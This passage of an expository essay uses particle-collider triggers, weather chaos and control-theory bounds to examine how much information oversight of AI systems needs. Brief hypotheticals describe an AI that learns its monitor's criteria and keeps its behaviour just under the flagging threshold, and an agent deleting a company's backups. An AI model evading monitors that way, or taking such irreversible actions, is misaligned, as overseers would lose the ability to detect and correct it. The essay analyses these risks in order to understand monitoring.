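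CICADA works earlier in the chain, before the hardware has identified any objects. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) describes CICADA's input as an 18-by-14-pixel image in which each pixel represents the energy in one region of the calorimeter. The full autoencoder is too large for the hardware, so CMS trained a much smaller network to predict its score directly. The two networks score an event in 50 to 80 nanoseconds.

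During 2024 they selected more than four billion events, including almost 740 million that no other hardware rule would have kept. Those extra events took up less than 1 per cent of the hardware stage's output. As a check, physicists looked at pairs of muons in the events AXOL1TL had chosen. The Z boson, a rare and heavy particle, stood out more clearly there than in random data, although nobody had programmed the network to look for it.

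Four-fifths of the selected events would also have passed an ordinary rule. CMS acknowledges that both networks favour events with many particles and high total momentum, which its conventional rules already catch. *DECADE* (2025) proposes adjusting the threshold according to an event's momentum, so that a low-momentum event counts as unusual if its score is high compared with other low-momentum events. In 2025, CMS also introduced a fifth version of AXOL1TL, which uses the rebuilding error as its score. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that this version caught a larger share of various simulated signals than a conventional rule based on total jet momentum, while using less of the budget.

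ATLAS has been more cautious. Its first anomaly trigger, GELATO, keeps one event every ten seconds, and the eventual target is ten per second.

The networks still depend on assumptions about the unknown, because people choose their inputs. An event that looks ordinary in those inputs gets a low score, however strange it is otherwise. The networks also need regular retraining, because a change in the detector or the beam can alter what counts as ordinary.

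Nobody yet knows whether the 740 million events contain anything new. CMS's *Should we look elsewhere for new physics?*, published in November 2026, reports that searches are under way. Vami reports that CMS has already applied five anomaly-detection methods to stored data from 2016 to 2018 and found no significant excess. In tests with simulated signals, all five were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than a search designed for the specific signal.

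### What a missed event costs

Operators do not need the discarded events to keep the collider safe. Separate monitors around the ring measure particles that stray from the beam, and if the losses pass a set level, the machine dumps the beam into a block of graphite to protect the magnets.

Physicists can also tolerate heavy losses because they draw conclusions from large samples. If the trigger keeps a known fraction ε of some kind of event, and *N* of them reach the disk, then about *N*/ε occurred. The relative statistical error is about 1/√*N*, so losing half the events makes it only 1.4 times as large. This correction fails when ε is zero, as it could be for a phenomenon nobody foresaw.

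Even then, the loss is usually temporary. The laws of physics do not change between runs, so a physicist who thinks of a new signature in 2027 can write a rule for it and collect examples when the collider restarts. Overseers of AI cannot count on an event happening again. An agent might delete a company's backups only once, and a better monitoring rule written the next day would not restore them.

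Particles also do not change their behaviour in response to the trigger, so an efficiency measured in one month remains valid in the next if the detector and beam stay the same. But an AI system that can work out what its monitor looks for could keep its behaviour just below the threshold for flagging it. The monitor might then catch 95 per cent of the test cases but almost none of the behaviour that matters.

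## Weather forecasting: how unmeasured detail grows

Atmospheric details that no instrument measured can change the weather across a continent within two weeks, whereas the events that CMS discards have no effect on the next collision. Forecasting is therefore a good test of the premise that omitted detail can affect what happens next. Meteorologists have worked out how fast the effects of missing detail grow and roughly how far ahead they can make useful predictions.

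### More variables than observations

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies global forecasts to national weather services. According to *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, the centre receives about 800 million observations a day, and about 60 million of them are available to its forecasting system after quality control. Most come from around 90 satellite instruments. The instruments detect radiation, and the centre has to infer temperature and humidity from it.

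ECMWF's physics-based model represents the atmosphere as columns of air about 9 kilometres apart, each with 137 levels. *IFS*, a guide from the German climate computing centre (DKRZ), lists 6.6 million columns, which makes about 900 million cells. ECMWF counts 452 billion values in a set of 51 parallel forecasts, or about 8.9 billion in each. ECMWF updates its estimate of the weather in 12-hour cycles, and each update has roughly one new observation for every 300 values in the model.

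Even 8.9 billion values are a crude summary of the atmosphere. The average cell contains nearly six million tonnes of air, and the model uses one temperature and one wind velocity for all of it. Many storm clouds are smaller than a cell, so the model estimates their combined effect with simplified formulas.

### Filling the gaps

Forecasters estimate what they did not observe by data assimilation, which combines the model's last forecast with new observations. ECMWF's method, called 4D-Var, uses that forecast to calculate what each instrument should have read at the time and place of its measurement. It then adjusts the model's starting state to bring the calculated readings closer to the real ones, while keeping the weather physically consistent. The adjusted state, called the analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast.

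Suppose the last forecast for a town is 10 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by the inverse of its squared error. The forecast then counts four times as much as the thermometer, and the estimate is (4 × 10 + 12)/5 = 10.4 °C.

The same reading also improves the estimate for a second town that has no thermometer. If forecast errors in the two towns are equally large and have a correlation of 0.8, the second town's estimate should rise by 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.3 degrees.

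The forecast also carries old observations forward. Air that passed over weather stations in Canada on Monday may be over the Atlantic on Tuesday, where there are few instruments, but the model has already calculated where it went. Dance points out that observations alone cannot describe the weather everywhere, and that ECMWF's newer AI forecasting system needs the same kind of analysis to start from. However, the analysis keeps the model's mistakes wherever there are too few observations to correct them.

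### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A system is chaotic if tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially, on average, until the two states are no more alike than two picked at random. This can happen even if exact laws govern the system and nothing in it is random. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz demonstrated it in 1963 with a model of convection that had only three variables. The time an error takes to double is a convenient measure of how chaotic a system is. Errors as large as those in today's forecasts double in about a day, according to Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*

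The doubling time gives a simple formula for how far ahead a forecast is useful. If an error starts at *e*₀ and doubles every *D* days, then after *t* days it is

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*).

Let *E* be the largest error the user can tolerate. The forecast reaches its horizon *T* when *e*(*T*) = *E*. Dividing both sides by *e*₀ and taking the base-2 logarithm gives

*T* = *D* × log₂(*E*/*e*₀).

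For example, suppose the wind in the analysis is wrong by 0.5 metres a second, the error doubles every day, and the user can tolerate an error of 8 metres a second. The error reaches that limit after four doublings, so the horizon is four days. Halving the initial error to 0.25 metres a second extends the horizon to five days. Each further halving adds just one more day, so a ten-day horizon needs an initial error 64 times smaller than the original, and a 30-day horizon needs one about 67 million times smaller.

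The formula works best while errors are small compared with the natural variation of the weather, because real errors grow more slowly as they approach their maximum size. Under the formula, long forecasts are extremely demanding, but good enough sensors could extend the horizon as far as anyone liked.

### Lorenz's finite limit

In 1969, Lorenz argued that the forecast horizon stays finite however good the sensors are. The formula assumes that all errors double at the same rate, but errors in small features grow faster. An error about a gust affects the forecast for the surrounding air within minutes, while an error about a large storm system takes days to have a comparable effect. Finer sensors remove the errors in larger features, but the remaining errors are in smaller features and grow faster.

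An idealised calculation shows how this produces a limit. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 63 per cent of the time (2^(−2/3)). Suppose errors take five days to spread from features 5,000 kilometres wide to features 10,000 kilometres wide, and that each step between smaller sizes takes 63 per cent as long as the step above it. The total time, even for errors that start in infinitely small features, is

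5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The table shows how long errors take to reach the largest features if sensors measure everything above a certain size perfectly and nothing below it.

| Largest features with errors | Time until errors reach 10,000 km |
|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 5.0 days |
| 1,250 km | 10.1 days |
| 160 km | 12.7 days |
| 20 km | 13.3 days |
| 2.4 km | 13.46 days |
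| Infinitely small | 13.51 days |

Measuring the weather in detail down to 2.4 kilometres instead of 20 would take about 64 times as many sensors across the Earth's surface and extend the forecast range by less than four hours. Perfect knowledge of all smaller detail would add little more than another hour.

The real atmosphere's energy follows this turbulent pattern only in features smaller than about 400 kilometres, so estimates of the actual limit rely on detailed simulations. Selz and Craig ran ICON, a physics-based model, from slightly different starting states and measured how quickly the forecasts diverged. They reduced the initial differences in steps, from the size of today's errors to a thousandth of that size. The horizon lengthened much as the formula predicts until the differences were about a tenth of today's errors. Below that, smaller differences grew faster, and the horizon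 levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

They also report that tiny differences between the two forecasts grow fastest in storm clouds, where condensing water releases heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, the forecasts have completely different clouds. Waves in the surrounding atmosphere and air flowing out of the storms carry the differences further. After about two weeks, the forecasts differ even in the largest weather patterns.

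Better observations would still help, because today's errors are about ten times larger than the level at which this process takes over. By the formula, reducing them tenfold would extend the forecast by log₂10, or about 3.3, doubling times.

### A challenge from machine learning

Some researchers now doubt that the limit is as short as two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 report that extrapolated from a five-day doubling time in an early model. They also cite criticism that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out processes needed to estimate the atmosphere's real limit. More complete simulations put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

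Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from a reconstruction of the weather between 1979 and 2015. They looked for starting conditions that would have led to accurate forecasts. For each of 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020, they ran GraphCast and compared its forecast with the actual weather. They calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted the values slightly and repeated the process. The final adjustments were about as large as the errors in a normal analysis.

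The average squared error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and every forecast improved by at least 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim repeated the search with higher numerical precision and fitted up to 32 days of weather. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and showed detectable skill for 33. No starting conditions should have worked for that long if small errors always ruined the large-scale forecast within two weeks. They suggested that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

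Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting conditions required knowing the outcome. The adjusted starting conditions also helped Pangu-Weather, another neural network, much less than GraphCast. They reduced error at four days by 62 per cent for GraphCast but only 21 per cent for Pangu-Weather. Much of the adjustment therefore probably compensated for flaws in GraphCast rather than correcting mistakes about the weather.

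Earlier evidence also suggested that such networks are a poor test of Lorenz's argument. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Pangu-Weather with ICON. They ran five forecasts with each model from conditions on 26 June 2021 that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The differences grew explosively in ICON during the first few hours, but slowly in Pangu-Weather from the start. After three days, their energy in Pangu-Weather was about 100,000 times too small. Since energy depends on the square of wind speed, the differences in wind were about 300 times too small. Pangu-Weather would therefore make it seem possible to forecast indefinitely far ahead, whether or not the real atmosphere allows it.

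Newer networks have not solved the problem. Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed rapid early growth, but it came from numerical noise. In two models, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also struggle to reproduce rapid small-scale growth. The clearest evidence comes from only one of them, NeuralGCM-ENS, because the other three began with differences at the 400-kilometre scale that were already about as large as they could get, which left little growth to test.

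Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute both the missing error growth and the networks' accuracy to coarse training data. They trained networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted those variables with about a seventh of the error of networks trained on complete data. The networks trained on complete data reproduced the real system's behavior better, including its rapid error growth.

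Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no rapid growth of small errors. The 1-hour version did show that growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that difference may come from errors building up over 24 times as many steps. Still, the toy atmosphere shows that a model can predict large features better when it leaves out small ones, because it learns their average effect without their fast-growing errors. But such a model cannot be used to test whether the omitted detail limits how far ahead anyone can predict the real atmosphere.

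Vonich and Hakim have since become less confident in their interpretation. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they used 36 starting times from 2017 to compare adjusting the starting conditions, as before, with adjusting GraphCast itself instead. Adjusting the starting conditions reduced the forecast error over ten days by 79 per cent, and adjusting the model reduced it by 76 per cent. The improvement from adjusting the starting conditions therefore does not show that the original ones were wrong. They now say that the 30-day result may partly reflect overfitting, in which a model matches one sequence of weather without capturing anything general.

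They also tried accepting only changes to the starting conditions that improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. On one standard measure of pressure patterns, GraphCast's improvement fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21 per cent. So some of the adjustments probably correct real errors in the analysis, but far fewer than the original result implied.

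A finite limit on weather prediction of roughly two to three weeks remains the better-supported view. The evidence for it comes mostly from simulations, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change.

### How fast chaos produces new information

Error growth can also be described as a flow of new information. One example is a system that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole part each time. In binary, each step moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. Someone who knows only the first ten digits can predict the leading digit now and for the next nine steps, but has no information about it after that. Each step moves one previously unknown digit into the first ten places, so the system produces one bit of new information per step.

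The general measure is the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. It is defined by dividing the system's possible states into a finite number of cells and recording which cell the system is in at regular intervals. An observer who has the whole record so far needs some average number of bits per unit of time to specify which cell comes next. The entropy is the upper limit of that number over all ways of dividing the states and all recording intervals. An ideal clock has an entropy of zero because the record of its past is enough to predict the next cell.

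In many chaotic systems, the entropy can also be calculated from the doubling times. Each independent direction in which errors grow contributes 1/*D* bits a day, where *D* is its doubling time in days. A system in which errors double every day in one direction and every two days in another produces 1.5 bits a day. The total for the atmosphere depends on how detailed the description is. A description of every gust has far more directions of growth, and much faster ones, than a description of the main pressure systems.

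### Observing again

Predicting a chaotic system far ahead is much harder than keeping track of its current state. In the doubling example, no feasible measurement of the starting number would reveal the leading digit a million steps later. But an observer who starts with ten known digits and reads one new digit after every step will still know ten digits of the current number after a million steps.

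Weather centres stay informed in much the same way. If errors double every day, they grow by a factor of about 1.41 in 12 hours. New observations that remove 29 per cent of the error every 12 hours will return it to its previous level, and this can continue indefinitely. Meteorologists can therefore have a good picture of today's weather even though nobody could have predicted it a month ago.

A controller can wait for a sufficiently accurate forecast if the forecast horizon is longer than the time the controller needs to respond. An airport can close a runway within an hour, and a city may need two or three days to evacuate before a hurricane, so both can wait. A farmer who chooses seed in March for an August harvest cannot, because no forecast of individual storms extends that far.

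Some slower parts of the climate system can be predicted further ahead. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) distinguishes fast weather, where chaos limits every model regardless of design, from slow processes that can allow useful forecasts beyond about 14 days for some regions and variables. Ocean temperatures, for example, change over months and affect rainfall far away.

### Weather on a date and climate

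Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on 14 January 2050, but London will almost certainly be warmer that July than that January. Climate is the statistics of weather over many years, such as the average July temperature or how often a river floods. Two simulations that start slightly differently will soon produce different storms, but their 30-year averages will be nearly the same, because the differences between individual storms largely cancel out, as differences between molecules do in a litre of air. Those averages depend mainly on conditions such as sunlight, greenhouse gases and the shape of the continents.

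Many decisions need only the statistics. An engineer can choose the height of a flood wall from how often the river reaches each level, without knowing when any flood will happen. But if the climate is changing, past frequencies are no longer a reliable guide, and the engineer needs a model that responds correctly to the change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that coarse training data could be a more serious problem for this task than for weather forecasting. AI weather models already struggle to predict extremes unlike any in their training data, and simplified models with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds to outside influences.

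## An unstable machine on a slow link: how much information control needs

A weather centre can only observe the atmosphere, but most controllers can also change what they observe. Control engineers have worked out how little information control needs, even when the system would fall over if left alone. One example is a tall machine that balances on a single ball. Every fifth of a second, a sensor sends a short message over a slow radio link to a controller, which replies with a command to the motor. Without corrections, a forward lean would double between messages, and a sideways lean would grow by half. The machine stays up only if the messages carry enough bits.

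### Ashby's law as a game

Ashby's law of requisite variety describes how many different responses a controller needs, and a small game shows where the law comes from. The game leaves out the growth of the lean. A gust tilts the machine forward by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 6. The controller learns the number and chooses one of three motor settings, which reduce the lean by 0, 2 or 4 degrees. The table shows the lean that remains, with the controller's best choices in bold.

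| Tilt from the gust | Motor takes off 0° | Motor takes off 2° | Motor takes off 4° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | **1°** | −1° | −3° |
| 2° | **2°** | 0° | −2° |
| 3° | 3° | **1°** | −1° |
| 4° | 4° | **2°** | 0° |
| 5° | 5° | 3° | **1°** |
| 6° | 6° | 4° | **2°** |

The machine always ends up leaning by 1 or 2 degrees. No rule can bring it to the same angle every time. The six angles in each column are all different, so each motor setting can produce a given angle for at most one size of gust, and the three settings together can do so for at most three of the six.

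In terms of entropy, Ashby's law is

*H*(outcome) ≥ *H*(disturbance) − *H*(response).

If the six gusts are equally likely, the disturbance has an entropy of log₂6, or about 2.58 bits. Three equally common responses have an entropy of log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. At least 1 bit of uncertainty about the final lean must therefore remain, and the bold choices leave exactly that much.

A response helps only if it depends on the gust. A motor that picks its setting at random has plenty of entropy but cancels nothing. The controller needs information about the gust, so a slow link can limit it just as a crude motor can. If the link carries one bit per gust, the controller can distinguish only two groups of gusts, and at least 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain no matter how many settings the motor has.

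Under the law, a controller needs fewer actions when the system absorbs some disturbances without help. If springs in the machine cancelled every tilt of 3 degrees or less, the controller would only have to deal with the three largest gusts. *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. Those two actions are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

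A looser target also helps. An operator who accepts any lean up to 2 degrees always succeeds in the game, with only three responses to six disturbances.

### What one bit of information can achieve

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that observe a system with controllers that act blindly. They proved that

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without it + information gathered.

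Each bit that a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one extra bit of the system's entropy. In the simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it blindly leaves it equally likely to be on or off. A controller that first reads the switch gains one bit and can then make sure the switch is always off, which removes exactly one bit of entropy.

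The information a controller needs depends partly on the actions available to it. If the controller had an "off" button that worked from either position, it would not need to read the switch. Similarly, a padded frame that closed around the balancing machine could push it upright from any angle without a sensor.

Touchette and Lloyd note that low entropy is not enough for control. A machine lying flat on the floor is in a very predictable position, but its operator would not consider it under control.

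The theorem requires more information when uncertainty grows whatever the controller does. Suppose the controller can only narrow the forward lean to between 1 and 2 degrees. Without a motor command, the lean would be between 2 and 4 degrees one step later. A command shifts both ends of this range by the same amount, so the range is still twice as wide as before. The controller therefore loses one bit of information about the lean at each step, and it must gather at least one bit per step to compensate.

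Touchette and Lloyd made the same kind of calculation for a chaotic system that a controller steers with small adjustments. The controller must gather information at least as fast as uncertainty grows under the least chaotic of its available settings. Chaos therefore sets a minimum rate of observation, but it does not by itself rule out control, even though it makes long-range weather forecasts unreliable.

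### The data-rate theorem

The balancing machine can fall in two directions. The data-rate theorem gives the exact rate its link must exceed to keep it upright. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, credit Tatikonda and Mitter with a version for disturbances of limited size, and Nair and Evans with one for disturbances that can occasionally be arbitrarily large. Both versions apply to linear systems, in which a lean twice as large grows by twice as much.

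Let η₁, η₂ and so on be the factors by which the system's independent variables grow in one step, and let *R* be the average number of bits the link carries per step. A controller can stabilise the system if and only if

*R* > log₂|η₁| + log₂|η₂| + …,

where the sum leaves out every factor below 1. For the balancing machine, the minimum is log₂2 + log₂1.5, or about 1.6 bits per step. This is only about 8 bits a second.

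In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues explain the minimum by comparing volumes, which are areas when there are two variables. The controller's uncertainty can be drawn as a rectangle, with the possible forward leans along one side and the possible sideways leans along the other. In one step the rectangle becomes 2 times as long and 1.5 times as wide, so its area triples. A message of *R* bits can identify which of 2*ᴿ* pieces of the rectangle contains the machine's true position. The largest piece has at least 1/2*ᴿ* of the area, so in the worst case each step multiplies the area by at least 3/2*ᴿ*.

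Motor commands move the rectangle but do not shrink it, so if 2*ᴿ* is less than 3, its area grows without limit, and some of the positions it covers must be far from upright.

A rate above the minimum is also enough, provided the sensor divides its bits sensibly between the two directions. Suppose the link carries 2 bits per step and the sensor sends them in batches of 10, every five steps. Over five steps, the range of possible forward leans grows by a factor of 32, and the range of sideways leans by a factor of about 7.6. The sensor can use 6 bits to identify which of 64 slices contains the forward lean and 4 bits to identify which of 16 slices contains the sideways lean. After each batch and the next five steps of growth, both ranges are about half as wide as before. The controller keeps steering the middle of the ranges towards upright, so the machine settles upright.

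The scheme sends nothing about variables that settle down by themselves, such as a vibration in the frame. They therefore add nothing to the minimum, as these examples show:

| System | Minimum bits per step |
|---|---|
| Balancing machine (growth factors 2 and 1.5) | 1.58 |
| The same machine with a million extra stable variables | 1.58 |
| The same machine with one extra variable that grows by 10% a step | 1.72 |
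| A system with a million variables that each grow by 1% a step | 14,000 |

The positions and velocities of the molecules in the machine and the surrounding air do not appear in the formula either. The required rate depends on how many directions are unstable and how fast errors grow in each. As the last row of the table shows, a large system with many slightly unstable parts may still need a fast link, so size and complexity matter if they add unstable directions.

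### Standing up and standing still

An engineer usually wants the machine to stand fairly still as well as to avoid falling over, and this takes more than the minimum rate. Suppose gusts shift the forward lean by up to half a degree either way in each step. Let *W* be the range of possible forward leans just before a message arrives, and let the message identify one of *M* equal slices. The range shrinks to *W*/*M*, doubles to 2*W*/*M*, and then widens by 1 degree because of the gust. It stays the same size from step to step when

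*W* = 2*W*/*M* + 1, which gives *W* = *M*/(*M* − 2).

| Slices per message | Bits per message | Range of possible leans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | grows without limit |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3° |
| 4 | 2 | 2° |
| 8 | 3 | 1.33° |
| 16 | 4 | 1.14° |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 1° |

Going from 2 bits to 4 makes the machine much steadier, but a perfect sensor would improve on 4 bits by only about a seventh of a degree. The remaining degree comes from gusts that arrive after the last message, which no sensor could have reported in time.

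The calculation covers the worst possible sequence of gusts, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them, as long as the opponent cannot exceed the size limit or tamper with the messages.

A high average rate is not enough if the link sometimes fails. Minero and colleagues studied links whose speed varies at random, including links that lose whole messages, and required the mean squared lean to stay within bounds. Whenever the link loses a message, the squared error in the forward lean grows fourfold. If the link loses a share *p* of messages and delivers the rest perfectly, the average squared error is multiplied by 4*p* in each step, so *p* must be below one quarter. A link that delivers 10 bits in 70 per cent of steps and nothing in the rest carries 7 bits per step on average, far more than the forward lean requires, but it does not meet the requirement because it fails in 30 per cent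 of steps.

Links that garble messages are harder to deal with than links that lose them, because the controller may act on a false reading. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, by Sahai and Mitter, examines such links. The effect of an error keeps doubling until later messages correct it, so the controller's information about old readings must become reliable very quickly. Anytime capacity measures how much information a link can carry while meeting this requirement, and it can be lower than the link's ordinary capacity.

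They also proved that for many noisy links, the chance of a lean beyond a given size falls no faster than an inverse power of that size. If the power is 3, for example, a lean ten times as large is only a thousand times rarer. Such a machine will eventually exceed any limit, although this may take much longer than its working life.

### The cost of near-perfect control

The data-rate theorem does not apply to every system that needs control. Random noise can make even a stable system drift too far from its target. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum information rate that covers such systems, including nonlinear ones. If someone switches off the controller, the system's entropy usually starts to rise, and its initial rate of increase is the least information per second that the controller needed.

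Their simplest example is a single bit that noise flips at random. Suppose the balancing machine has a safety latch that vibration flips about once a second, whether it is open or closed, and the controller has to keep it closed for a share ρ of the time. The minimum is

(2ρ − 1) × log₂(ρ/(1 − ρ)) bits per second.

| Share of time closed | Minimum bits per second |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
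| 99% | 6.5 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 |
| 99.99% | 13.3 |
| 100% | unlimited |

Perfect control of this latch would require an infinite rate of information, so the argument that finite monitoring rules out a guarantee is correct here if "guarantee" means 100 per cent. But from a 90 per cent success rate upwards, each tenfold cut in failures requires only 3 to 4 more bits a second.

A controller can reach the minimum by sometimes flipping the latch the wrong way. A controller that never made this mistake would need more information to achieve the same result. Very little information is enough when the goal is modest. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria steer towards food using about a hundredth of a bit per second.

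### Whether a controller needs a model

The slogan of Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. This might seem to imply that a controller with an incomplete model is bound to fail.

The theorem itself is narrower. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in one fixed way. In the game with the gusts, the best rule is to subtract nothing from tilts of 1 or 2 degrees, 2 degrees from tilts of 3 or 4, and 4 degrees from tilts of 5 or 6. This rule counts as a "model" of the gusts, although it only sorts six gusts into three groups. The mathematical term is a homomorphic image, a simplified copy that may merge many states into one. The theorem therefore allows a model to leave out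 details, such as the difference between 1 and 2 degrees here.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof does not establish the slogan even on its own terms, because it covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity. The paper credits this criticism to earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth. Suppose the motor had two identical settings that each took off 2 degrees, and the controller tossed a coin to choose between them. The controller would regulate the machine just as well, but its choice would no longer depend only on the gust.

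The setting is also very restricted. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) says the original theorem assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, which a controller on a slow link lacks. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes that the theorem does not seem immediately useful for neural networks, partly because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. A regulator that always knocked the machine over would also count as optimal, because the theorem defines success as low entropy.

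Virgo and colleagues proved a replacement theorem that drops these assumptions. They start with a set of acceptable states, such as all leans below 5 degrees, and call an agent a good regulator if it can keep the system in that set indefinitely from at least one starting point. They show that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them when new readings arrive. For instance, if the balancing machine's controller has stored the range "1 to 2 degrees forward", an observer can treat this as a belief about the lean.

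The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief an observer can attribute to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always build a model first. Their proof covers systems without randomness, and they say it is not obvious how to extend it to random ones. Still, the doorstop shows that success at a task does not imply a detailed internal model, because the environment may account for most of that success.

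### Where the assumptions fail

All these minimum rates assume that the controller can carry out its corrections. Suppose the motor can reduce the lean by at most 3 degrees per step. A forward lean of 4 degrees doubles to 8, and the motor brings it back to 5. The next two steps take it to 7 and then 11 degrees. Once the lean exceeds 3 degrees, the machine will fall even if the controller has a perfect reading of every molecule in it. A link barely above the minimum rate is risky because it may let the lean grow larger than the motor can correct.

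The controller also needs information about how the machine behaves. If the growth factor is unknown but constant, the controller can estimate it by comparing successive leans. A growth factor that keeps changing is harder to handle. Suppose a shifting load makes the factor for the forward lean vary unpredictably from step to step, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Even with an exact reading of the lean, the controller can cancel only the average growth. The unpredictable part is typically 1.2 times the lean, so the mean squared lean grows by at least 44 per cent each step. A faster link would not help, because the missing information is about how the load will shift next.

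Real machines are also nonlinear, so a lean of 40 degrees may not grow ten times as fast as a lean of 4. Nair and colleagues extended the theorem to smooth nonlinear systems without noise, provided the controller can bring the system close to its target from any allowed starting point. The minimum data rate then depends only on the growth factors very near the target. They present their method as a proof that this rate is achievable, not as a practical design, because it ignores robustness and computing power.

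No single formula covers all nonlinear systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) distinguishes between bringing a system to a point, keeping it within a region, and stabilising it from any starting state. Similar methods work for all three tasks when the system is linear, but the tasks are fundamentally different when it is nonlinear. A controller that holds the machine upright with 2 bits per step may therefore need a different rate to recover from a hard push.

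Finally, these theorems apply only once someone has defined the target as a measurable quantity with acceptable limits. That is easy for "upright", which a cheap sensor can measure, but much harder for "acts as its users intend". Anyone who wants to apply the theorems to an AI system first has to identify measurable quantities and show that keeping them within bounds would keep the system safe, and the theorems don't help with that step.

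### Small models that people cannot follow

A controller can often work with a small model, but people may be unable to understand that model. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, studied this trade-off in simulated worlds where developers could test an AI agent before using it in the real world. Such a simulation is faithful if it produces each possible outcome with the right probability for every sequence of actions the agent might take. A simulation for a simple robot can leave out quantum effects and places the robot cannot reach. If the probabilities are right, the robot cannot tell the simulation from the real world, however intelligent it is.

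Designers can shrink the simulation by merging states that have the same effect on everything the agent could ever observe. If two arrangements of pipes behind a wall make no difference to the robot, one state can represent both. This saves memory without distorting the test, but it does not always produce the smallest possible model.

Rosas and colleagues go further by allowing some of the model's internal probabilities to be negative. The model still gives correct probabilities for observable outcomes, and a known procedure can always reduce it to the fewest possible states. But this most compact model is opaque to the people who use it. They cannot follow a simulated history from one state to the next, because a program cannot select a state with a probability of −20 per cent.

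Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for every purpose. The smallest model that an agent could keep up to date from its own experience treats two histories as the same state whenever they lead to identical predictions. An investigator tracing an accident back to its causes may want a model that also runs backwards in time, which only some models can do.

Their results require the simulation to reproduce the real probabilities exactly, and they leave approximate models to future work. The results also concern test environments rather than the monitoring of an AI system in use. But a similar choice could arise in monitoring. A program might need only a few numbers to predict that a system is about to fail, while an engineer deciding what to repair would need a larger record of how the failure developed.

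## A language model: recording and reading its internal activity

The balancing machine's controller needs only a measurement of how far the machine is leaning. Nobody has such a simple measurement of whether an AI system is acting as its users intend, so some researchers look for evidence inside the system. This evidence is physically easy to collect because an operator can copy any number in a computer's memory exactly and without disturbing it. Nobody can measure the molecules in a litre of air that way.

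A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the list. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They depend on the text and on the model's weights, numbers that training adjusts but that stay fixed when people use the model.

### The size of a full record

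Meta has published the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024 with weights that anyone can download. It has 126 layers, and each layer passes on 16,384 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, these main activations take up

126 × 16,384 × 2 ≈ 4.1 million bytes per token.

The token is one of 128,256 possibilities, so recording it takes about 17 bits (log₂ 128,256). The main activations take up about two million times as much space.

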